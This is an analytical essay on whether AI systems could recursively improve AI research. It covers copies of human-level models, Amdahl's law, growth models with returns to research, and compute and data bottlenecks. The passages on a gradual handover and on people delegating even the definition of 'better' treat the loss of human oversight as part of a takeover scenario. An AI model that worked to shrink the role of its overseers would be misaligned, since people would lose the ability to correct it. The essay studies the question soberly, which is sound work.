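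The scale's levels depend on which decisions a machine makes, while Bostrom's crossover depends on how much of the improving it does. A program that tries a million settings overnight, following a procedure an engineer wrote, may do nearly all the work and still be at the first level.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) places its system at the first three levels. The researchers had an AI agent, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code, write programs for a simulated two-armed robot, run them, study what went wrong and repair them. The agent succeeded at four of seven tasks and produced seven finished programs, five of which met their targets in the first draft. In all eight controlled comparisons, repairing an earlier program produced a better one than starting from nothing. When the researchers kept the best of several attempts from nothing, repair won only five of the eight.

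The programs improved, but the weights, instructions and tools of the agent that wrote them stayed the same. The agent did nearly all the programming, while the researchers chose the tasks and set the standard, which was success in at least 95 per cent of trials with no safety stops. On the hardest task, the agent scored between 78 and 95 out of 100 in every campaign, but none passed because each had at least three safety stops.

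Claims about the fifth level are hard to check. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies of AI systems that improve themselves, 26 of which claimed to have produced a better improver. A fair test gives the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then compares what they build. Only four of the 26 did this. Without such a test, the later improver may look better just because it had a better system to work on.

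Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that present experiments lead towards full self-improvement. In UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, he points out that systems have used feedback to improve their performance for decades. He thinks it is far harder to build an AI that can do research by itself, develop its own training and hardware, and test the results in the real world. One recent system, A-Evolve-Training, slightly raised a language model's test scores over four rounds of training, which is still some way from designing a successor.

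A single level of ability may also be too simple to describe a whole laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists people who work on theory, write code, build the computing systems, look for new training data and check models for safety. A machine may soon be able to write all the code but still be unable to negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. Suppose five such jobs are equally important and machines take them over in 2026, 2028, 2029, 2033 and 2040. Machines would do most of the work from 2029, but the people in the last two jobs might notice nothing special that year.

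For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement to specify how much humans are involved and where. According to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some companies count any contribution by AI to improving a model as recursive self-improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. The computer scientist John Thickstun of Cornell University says that by the first definition, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

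### Where a gradual handover ends

People could hand over the work of improving AI gradually and still end up with almost nothing to do. If they do half of it today and their share halves every year, after ten years they will do about 0.05 per cent. No single year would be a turning point, but the result would be hardly different from that of a sudden takeover. People and machines would improve AI together only for a time, and machines would eventually do nearly all of the work.

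Some of the companies expect roughly this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that the trend, "taken far enough", points to a system that designs its own successor autonomously, though this isn't inevitable. People's share of the work could also shrink quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The article compares this with the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

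Defenders of the partnership can reply that people may still be indispensable even if they do only a small share of the work. If machines do 99 per cent of a project but can't identify which results are worth having, the usefulness of their work depends on the 1 per cent that people do. People would move to different work rather than disappear from research. New Atlas quotes a claim that ASI-Evolve, an AI research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, would move people from solving problems to defining them.

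This partnership works only while machines can't define problems well. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain suggests that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better" that its successor has to meet. People would then have handed over the task that was supposed to keep them involved. In Kurzweil's version, people would still take part because they had merged with machines, but this depends on implants that don't exist.

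The better reply is that the partnership may end, but the years before then still matter. While people do part of the work, they can see what the machines are doing, find out which tasks go wrong and refuse to hand over more. They would have no such chance if machines took over suddenly. How much this helps depends on how long the partnership lasts, and Zittrain thinks that anybody with a firm timetable is "deluded or selling something". If it lasts for decades, people could learn from many mistakes. But on Davidson's forecast, AI would go from being able to do a fifth of all jobs to all of them in three years. A government that began drafting a law at the start of that period and took four years to pass it would finish a year too late.

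## What a human-level machine would add to AI research

Once a laboratory has trained a human-level machine, it can run copies on as many computers as it can spare, without training each one. Hiring a researcher adds only one person, who took some 25 years to raise and educate and works perhaps 40 hours a week. The parity argument, that a machine no better than people is no better at improving machines, overlooks this difference because it treats a human-level machine as one more researcher.

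### Copies, speed and shared notes

A week has 168 hours, so a machine that works at a person's pace without rest does the work of about four full-time people. It may also work faster than a person. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* equates a researcher's working day with about 500,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The figure is based on how much models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, one copy would write about three million tokens in 24 hours, or six days' worth of research, if it never had to wait for an experiment to finish, though in practice it often would.

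Copies are also easier to bring up to date than human recruits. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that new copies can start with identical weights and background information, and can exchange code and experiment logs without years of schooling. If one copy writes down what it has learned, every other copy can read the notes at once. Trammell adds that copies presumably won't leave to found a competitor.

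A human recruit does have one advantage over another copy of a model, because she has made different mistakes from her colleagues, while copies tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects further training to eventually make teams of machines more varied than human teams, but says they are much less varied today.

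None of this helps if the machine costs too much to copy. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, a human-level machine that cost $10 billion a year to run would cost about $150,000 a year eight years later. The parity argument could therefore hold for the first such machine but stop holding within a decade.

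### How many copies could one company run?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI alone could run enough AI to do the work of about 20 million researchers. This figure comes from dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that the company's computing power for running models can generate by 500,000 tokens per researcher. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. It also assumes that a machine with expert ability would cost about as much to run as today's models, but the first one might cost far more.

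The estimate counts days of work, so it already includes the advantages of speed and working overnight. At 35 tokens a second, OpenAI would be running about 3.3 million programs, each doing the work of six people.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gave an earlier estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do, and it combined two methods. One used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which implies 80 million workers. The other used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that people had also done, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million. The estimate assumed OpenAI's computers were equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's total at about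 1.7 million for 2025, which on its own would raise the estimate by about half.

Epoch AI also mentions an older method, which divides a company's computing power by a guess at the computing power of a human brain. That gives only about 100,000 workers, but this is still ten times Epoch AI's rough count of everyone employed at the leading AI companies, many of whom aren't researchers.

The computers that would run these artificial researchers are already in use, however. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* roughly estimates that an AI company might use 60 per cent of its computing power to serve customers, 30 per cent to train the next model and 10 per cent for experiments. If the company ran millions of artificial researchers on its training computers, it might not have enough computing power left to train the model they were designing. This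 is a good objection to the largest numbers. But one per cent of 20 million researchers is still 200,000, and a company could probably find the computing power to run that many without stopping any of its other work.

### From more researchers to faster research

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and gains 200,000 machines, each equal to one of them. (All the inputs here are illustrative, including the exponents below.) The labour available rises from 1,000 to 201,000, or 201-fold. Research wouldn't go 201 times faster, because many of the machines would try the same ideas or get in each other's way. A common way to allow for this is

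speed-up = (growth in labour)^λ

where λ (lambda) is 1 if nobody's work overlaps and smaller if it does. With λ = 0.4, research goes 201^0.4, or about 8.3, times faster. With λ = 0.7, it goes about 41 times faster.

If the field gained one machine instead of 200,000, the same formula with λ = 0.4 would give a speed-up of 0.04 per cent. The parity argument is right about one machine, but its assumption that there would be only one is wrong.

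Nobody knows the right value of λ for such a large increase in labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages estimates from three areas of AI research and gets 1.40. With that value, 201 times the labour would make research nearly 1,700 times faster, which is hard to believe. The estimates come from years in which computing power was growing along with the number of researchers, so better computers may have made possible some of the gains attributed to researchers. According to the paper itself, such models may also fail for very large amounts of labour.

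Trammell doubts that any fixed exponent can be right, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, build it and test it before they know what to try next. AI research has similar delays. A large training run can take three months or more, and 200,000 machines would have to wait for its result just as 1,000 people do. Better tools can raise this limit on the speed of progress. In the factory, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at once.

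This makes faster researchers more valuable than additional ones. If λ is 0.4, ten times as many researchers make research only about 2.5 times faster. Researchers who each think and work ten times as fast don't add any overlap, so they could in principle make it ten times faster if experiments sped up as much. Experiments probably wouldn't, but any research project includes some time spent thinking, and a fast machine would save most of that.

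### When people still have to do part of the work

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, explained in 1967 why adding processors to a computer can be disappointing. Some parts of a program have to run one step at a time, and extra processors don't help with those. The same reasoning applies if people must still do a share s of research at the old pace while everything else goes k times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

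However large k becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s. If people do a fifth of the work, so that s = 0.2, the ceiling is 5. The ceiling of about 6.7 from Licklider's diary has the same form. Putting the speed-ups from the worked example into the formula gives these results:

| How much faster the machines' part goes | People do nothing | People do 5% | People do 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 times (λ = 0.4) | 8.3 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
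| 41 times (λ = 0.7) | 41 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 20 | 5 |

If people do 20 per cent of the work, making the machines' part about five times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 3.4 to 4.6. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to commercial aviation, where engineers must build and fly prototypes, regulators must approve them and airlines must replace their fleets. He guesses that AI could help with 30 per cent of what holds aviation back, so even perfect AI would make progress only about 1.4 times faster. AI research should have fewer such delays because it happens mostly on computers.

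The result depends heavily on s, which nobody has measured properly. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that published estimates for knowledge work come from studies of how people spend their time now. None of them measures the least that people would have to do. A researcher may spend a fifth of her week choosing experiments because no machine can do it, or because no one has yet tried using a machine for it.

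If the machine really is at human level, no intellectual part of research has to be left to people, so Amdahl's law is most useful for machines that are human-level at most research tasks but not all of them. People might still do some of the research because it's legally required, managers don't trust the machines, or firms are slow to change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research "automatable" once AI can make equally good improvements at equal cost, whether or not people still have jobs in it.

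Even there, it can mislead, because the speed-up of 3.4 assumes that people sit idle while the machines work. If researchers start a second project while machines carry out the first, the field can get close to its ceiling of 5. The ceiling rises if AI also speeds up the part that people do. For example, if an AI assistant's summaries let a researcher judge results in half the time, her share falls from 0.2 to 0.1 of the original time, the ceiling rises to 10, and the speed-up of 3.4 becomes 5.1.

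People can also change what they do. A researcher who can run only one experiment must choose carefully among forty ideas. If machines can test all forty by morning, she can skip most of that thinking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones treats the strength of such bottlenecks as something to measure, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them, whereas in Amdahl's law the bottleneck is always as strong as possible.

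The human share of the work may still be hard to reduce. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models people and AI working together and assumes that the work of specifying a task, checking it and correcting errors grows with the size of the task. If so, giving machines bigger projects wouldn't free people from that work. This is an assumption in a simple model rather than a finding, but it will probably seem plausible to people who have reviewed a very long piece of machine-written code.

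### An eightfold rise in code

AI systems in 2026 fall short of human level on most definitions, but they already do enough research work for people to estimate how much it helps. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In his July 2026 note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tries to estimate how this affected researchers' total output.

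He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI hasn't helped with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. He then uses a standard formula from economics:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times the code gives √8, so each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done.

The formula assumes that code can partly make up for a lack of other work, and Kwa checks how much the result depends on how easily it can do so. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must make coding about 23 times faster for code output still to rise eightfold. That saves so much time that total output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, researchers spend 95 per cent of their time coding, coding need be only 4.2 times faster, and total output rises about 3.1-fold. The result hardly changes, largely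 by luck, because the formula is least sensitive to this assumption when code output rises about 7.4-fold (e squared), which is close to eightfold.

The calculation also tests the strict version of Amdahl's law. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and spent half their time on each, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produced. They produced eight times as much, so either the proportions aren't fixed or much of the new code isn't useful.

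Kwa takes that second possibility seriously. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic now uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa also gives examples of code his colleagues would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project. In a version of his model where AI helps most with unimportant code, a 4.4-fold increase means researchers get 1.8 to 2.1 times as much done. His own central estimate is about 2.5 times.

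Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one measure. He suggests that the code might be 1.5 times wordier and much of it nearly worthless, leaving about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's first formula would then give a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Anthropic has said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Its staff put their own gain at about four times, but people are poor judges of this. In METR's trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

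Rush's figures are guesses, but so is Kwa's assumption that researchers spent half their time coding, and a single company's line count isn't enough to show whether 1.6 or 2.8 is right. Either figure is a problem for the parity argument, because it would mean that machines below human level had already raised researchers' output by more than half.

Speeding up researchers speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rule suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with researchers' speed to the power 0.55. Under this rule, making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall rate of progress.

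### Chess after the machines drew level

Chess is the best-known case of people working with machines that already matched their ability. In 1998, the year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each using a computer, much as Vinge had proposed.

In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Hydra, a specialized chess machine, did poorly. Kasparov later concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong machine alone.

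The last well-known result in favour of teams of people and computers is from a freestyle tournament in 2014, where they won 53 games and computers alone won 42. A computer alone reportedly won a similar tournament in 2017. So people seem to have remained useful for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and perhaps for seventeen.

The evidence for these dates is thin. There were only a handful of tournaments, and the organisers didn't give teams and lone computers equal equipment. Cramton and Stephen could compare suggestions from several programs, so some of their advantage may have come from using more than one program, which a computer could do by itself. The 2014 totals mean little without the number of games each side played. The end of the advantage is also hard to date, because nearly every game in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers, is now a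 draw. A person might still help a little without winning any more games.

People could stay useful in research for longer than they did in chess. A chess program can do the whole job, and a person who overrules a stronger program usually makes the pair play worse. In a laboratory, people can do one task while machines do another, and a bad suggestion may waste only one experiment. Researchers also have to decide what is worth finding out, whereas the rules of chess define winning.

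Other differences, though, suggest that people would remain useful for less time than they did in chess. A person can consider every move in a slow chess game, but she couldn't consider every decision made by 200,000 machines without delaying them. People also wrote the programs that replaced the chess programs of 2005, and they worked at human speed. Machines that do AI research would help build the machines that might make their human partners unnecessary, so people might get far less than the eight years they had in chess.

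## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

Even if machines did all AI research, AI could still improve more slowly each year. The machines would presumably find the easy improvements first, and the rest might be so hard that better machines would make less progress than their predecessors. For an intelligence explosion, the researchers' ability has to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. Bostrom includes a term for that difficulty in his rate equation, and Chalmers assumes in his proportionality thesis that it won't be an obstacle, but neither says what numbers to expect.

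### A growth model with two exponents

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how technology in general improves. Applied to AI software, it says that

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software capability, the amount of intellectual work AI software can do on a fixed number of chips. R is research input and k is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research effort produces growth about 1.4 times slower after each doubling of A.

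With a fixed human workforce, R stays the same and growth must slow. If the first doubling of A takes six months, the second takes about eight and a half and the third takes twelve. AI companies have offset this by adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

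Now suppose that AI does all the research. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, the amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling A therefore doubles the research workforce without a single new chip. R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k′ × A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and stays exponential if they are equal. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though machines do everything. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The dividing line between accelerating and slowing growth is r = 1.

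This is because keeping growth steady through one doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research input, while that doubling supplies twice as many AI researchers. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2 and research input has to rise only about 1.8-fold. Twice as many researchers is more than enough, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and research input has to rise about 2.5-fold, which is more than a doubled workforce can provide.

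Suppose again that the first doubling takes six months. In the first case, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and in the second case 1.15 times as long:

| Doublings of A | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (about a thousandfold) | 45 months | 60 months | 10 years |
| 20 (about a millionfold) | 67 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| 40 (about a trillionfold) | 84 months | 20 years | 857 years |
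| Infinitely many | 90 months | Never | Never |

The first column shows a finite-time singularity, but for the first few years it looks much like ordinary exponential growth. Even the last column shows a thousandfold improvement in ten years, which would be extraordinary in almost any other technology.

Some older arguments for a singularity leave out β. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes one. In that argument, computing speed doubles every two years, and once computers do the research, it doubles every two years of their subjective time. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so the argument puts the singularity four years after machines reach human level. This corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in the growth model, where the hundredth improvement is no harder to find than the first.

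The relation doesn't have to follow a power law, either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a growing population of AI researchers in which each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the population. Growth is then doubly exponential, another case of faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote. A post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, suggests that growth could be much slower, by analogy with chess, where looking further ahead takes steeply rising amounts of computing. If intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly as T log T over time T. Going from 1,000 units of time to 10,000 would then raise it only about thirteenfold. The post's author thinks it very plausible that machine design has returns like this, but says that nobody can know for sure.

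Human population growth is one long precedent for acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years, the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which led to better techniques that could feed still more people. Growth kept accelerating until people in richer countries began to have fewer children.

### Why an accelerating curve has to stop

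In the example with r = 1.2, a doubling takes 11 days by month 84 and 17 hours about five months later. Soon after that, the equation gives a doubling time of one second. No laboratory could train and test a large model in even 17 hours with equipment anything like today's.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. The equations above leave it out by letting every improvement start producing further improvements immediately. If each generation instead takes three months, capability stays finite at every date, because only four generations fit into a year. This is true even if the first generation is ten times as capable as its predecessor, the next a hundred times and the next ten thousand times. Growth has a true asymptote only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The paper predicts that a period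 of faster-than-exponential growth will end when the generation time can't fall any further.

Laboratories may be able to shorten each round of improvement a good deal. Changing the software around a model, or giving an existing model some extra training, takes less time than training a new one from scratch. A laboratory that relied on these shorter rounds could keep accelerating its progress for longer, provided the small changes were worth making.

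Capability may also have a ceiling, since any given task presumably requires some minimum amount of computing. The growth curve would then be the early part of an S-curve, though capability might still increase by many orders of magnitude within a few years. Hutter similarly thinks that the laws of physics probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching them would be a reasonable approximation to one.

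The model's A also measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the model describes a rapidly growing number of AI researchers who may be no cleverer than the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more than improving efficiency.

### Estimates of the returns

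In most industries, ideas have become harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, fields from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. They say that studies of software, including a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, reach a similar result. Software progress does not keep accelerating on its own without an additional feedback loop, such as AI labour.

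That is weaker evidence against an explosion than it may seem. It means β is greater than zero, so a fixed workforce would make slower and slower progress. But β is also greater than zero in the example with r = 1.2, where progress accelerates as soon as AI does the research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. The method is valid only while growth is fairly steady. They take both efficiency and research input to be tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1, the dividing line.

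The figure is uncertain because other published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for the basic training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. If research input still triples, those two estimates give r values of about 0.4 and 2.1. Research input is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how large that share has become.

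Knowing r would not be enough, because AI doesn't yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI alone makes AI progress speed up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

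They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In past models, each extra point on the index has corresponded to roughly 15 per cent more computing power, and they assume that a 15 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency also adds one point. If r is 1, producing that gain takes about 15 per cent more research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

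Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over the 16 points, that is an estimated speedup of about 9 per cent a point, though Cunningham and colleagues consider fourfold very likely too high. Under the rule Thomas Kwa used to convert faster researchers into faster research, the research itself speeds up by closer to 5 per cent a point.

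But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones. The threshold would also be lower if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year. In that case r would be 2.1, each point would have to add only about 7 per cent, and the loop would already sustain itself on the fourfold figure. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, called the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper is most useful for showing which measurements would settle the question, several of which AI companies could publish.

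Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical, based on their own economic model. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Noah Smith's economics blog, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### Low-hanging fruit

A loop that passes the test may later fail it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI agents are good at improving only one of them. If they cut the computing power that process needs by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by almost half, and further improvements to the same process hardly reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process. It can also end because a process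 is already near its limit. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, no one can make it more than twice as fast.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks the low apples but gains very little from searching further. METR found a similar pattern when it measured the cost of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with human contributors suggested that their work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. An AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agent's results come from a single run, and a better model might get further. Still, they are direct evidence that returns can fall faster for machines than for people on the same task.

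If agents stay confined to tasks like this, progress could also be narrow. Algorithms might improve quickly, along with mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, while AI improved little at work whose results are slow to arrive or hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. They add that it might produce a way for models to learn from far less data, which would help in every area.

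### Naam's estimate and his choice of measures

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is much smaller, and a loop less than twice as strong would close it.

Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Its models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than in the other months. On METR's standard coding tasks, an early version of Claude Mythos reached the same success rate on tasks of three hours. Extending that trend to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives about four hours, 16 times the length in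 OpenAI's own records. To Naam, this suggests that real research is far harder for AI than the benchmarks imply, though he acknowledges that the tasks differ too much for a like-for-like comparison.

The gap is evidence against forecasts that infer automated research directly from benchmark scores. It may not measure the strength of the feedback loop, because the OpenAI figures record success without human help, while the loop needs only more research for the same human effort. Suppose a model fails at one 15-minute task in five, and a researcher checks each result in a minute and redoes the failed task herself. Five tasks then take her about 20 minutes instead of 75, even though the model's unaided record would still look poor.

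Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they gave better models vaguer and harder tasks of the same length, the success rate could stay flat while the models improved. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out without a measure of difficulty other than time.

Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. Two months later, METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI had caused most of it. But *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, notes the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster.

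This stems from a disagreement about what kind of work AI research is. Naam expects machines to far exceed people wherever they can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers in software, as in chess or formal mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is close to that kind of work. In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he says that wherever AI could get thousands of rounds of practice with checkable answers, it went from worse than most people to better than the best of them within a few years. If he is right, a flat line over seven months is weak evidence about the next two years. But many results in AI research are slow to check because they need a large training run, and for those Naam's view seems safer.

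He expects AI to advance extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. Smith argues in his blog post that steady progress alone would make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

### When research runs short of computing power

Adding a million AI researchers would not increase the number of chips, and their experiments would need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its models, and the other 90 per cent on experiments and on training that never directly reached a product.

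To include this in the growth model, suppose that research input is the square root of labour times experiments, and that the number of experiments is fixed. Doubling A still doubles the AI workforce but raises research input only 1.4-fold. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth rate is now proportional to A^(0.3−0.5) instead of A^(0.6−0.5). Each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so growth slows down, as in the case with r = 0.75, instead of exploding. If labour can't replace experiments at all, the extreme case assumed in Amdahl's law, research input doesn't rise and AI researchers do no better than a fixed human workforce.

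A lot therefore depends on how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Clever researchers can compensate to some extent, for instance by choosing experiments better, stopping hopeless ones early or learning more from each result. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing by using changes in their relative prices. If companies shift readily from one to the other when prices change, the two are good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

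*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Anson Ho, presents this and the difficulty of finding new algorithms as two of the main reasons for disagreement about a software explosion. In the cleanest test, a laboratory would give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but using AI labour in place of people would cost less. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

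The number of experiments might also grow. If better software lets a laboratory run the same experiment on half the chips, the number of experiments can double along with A, and research input doubles again. The accelerating case then returns, unless models keep growing and only large experiments give reliable results about large models.

There is some evidence that scale matters. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula, in which C is capability and T is the computing power for training:

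C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough computing power for the better algorithms to use. A software explosion would stop there until somebody built more data centres.

But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept buying more chips and rewarded ideas that used them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or machines might look for ideas that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. It is hard to predict from past data how well that search would go, because the leading companies have never had to rely on it. Hutter discussed a simulated society of intelligent programs with fixed computing resources, and thought an intelligence explosion there was implausible even if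 the programs improved their algorithms.

Data could also limit progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. AI may be able to supply some of the data needed. Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments, the practice problems that models learn from by trial and error.

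Computing power can also grow because AI improves. A better model brings in more money, which pays for more chips, which help to produce a better model. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, although outside investors still fund most of their spending. This larger loop could keep progress accelerating after the software loop no longer could, but it would be limited by the pace of construction and would depend on other people's consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

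### What an observer inside would notice

Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world and asks what would happen if its computers kept getting faster.

If a simulated world sped up uniformly, its inhabitants would not notice, because their clocks would speed up along with their conversations. Through a window onto the real world, they would see people outside becoming slower but no less intelligent. If computing speed rose towards infinity within a finite time, the inhabitants could live through an endless future while only that finite time passed outside, but the speedup would not make any of them more intelligent.

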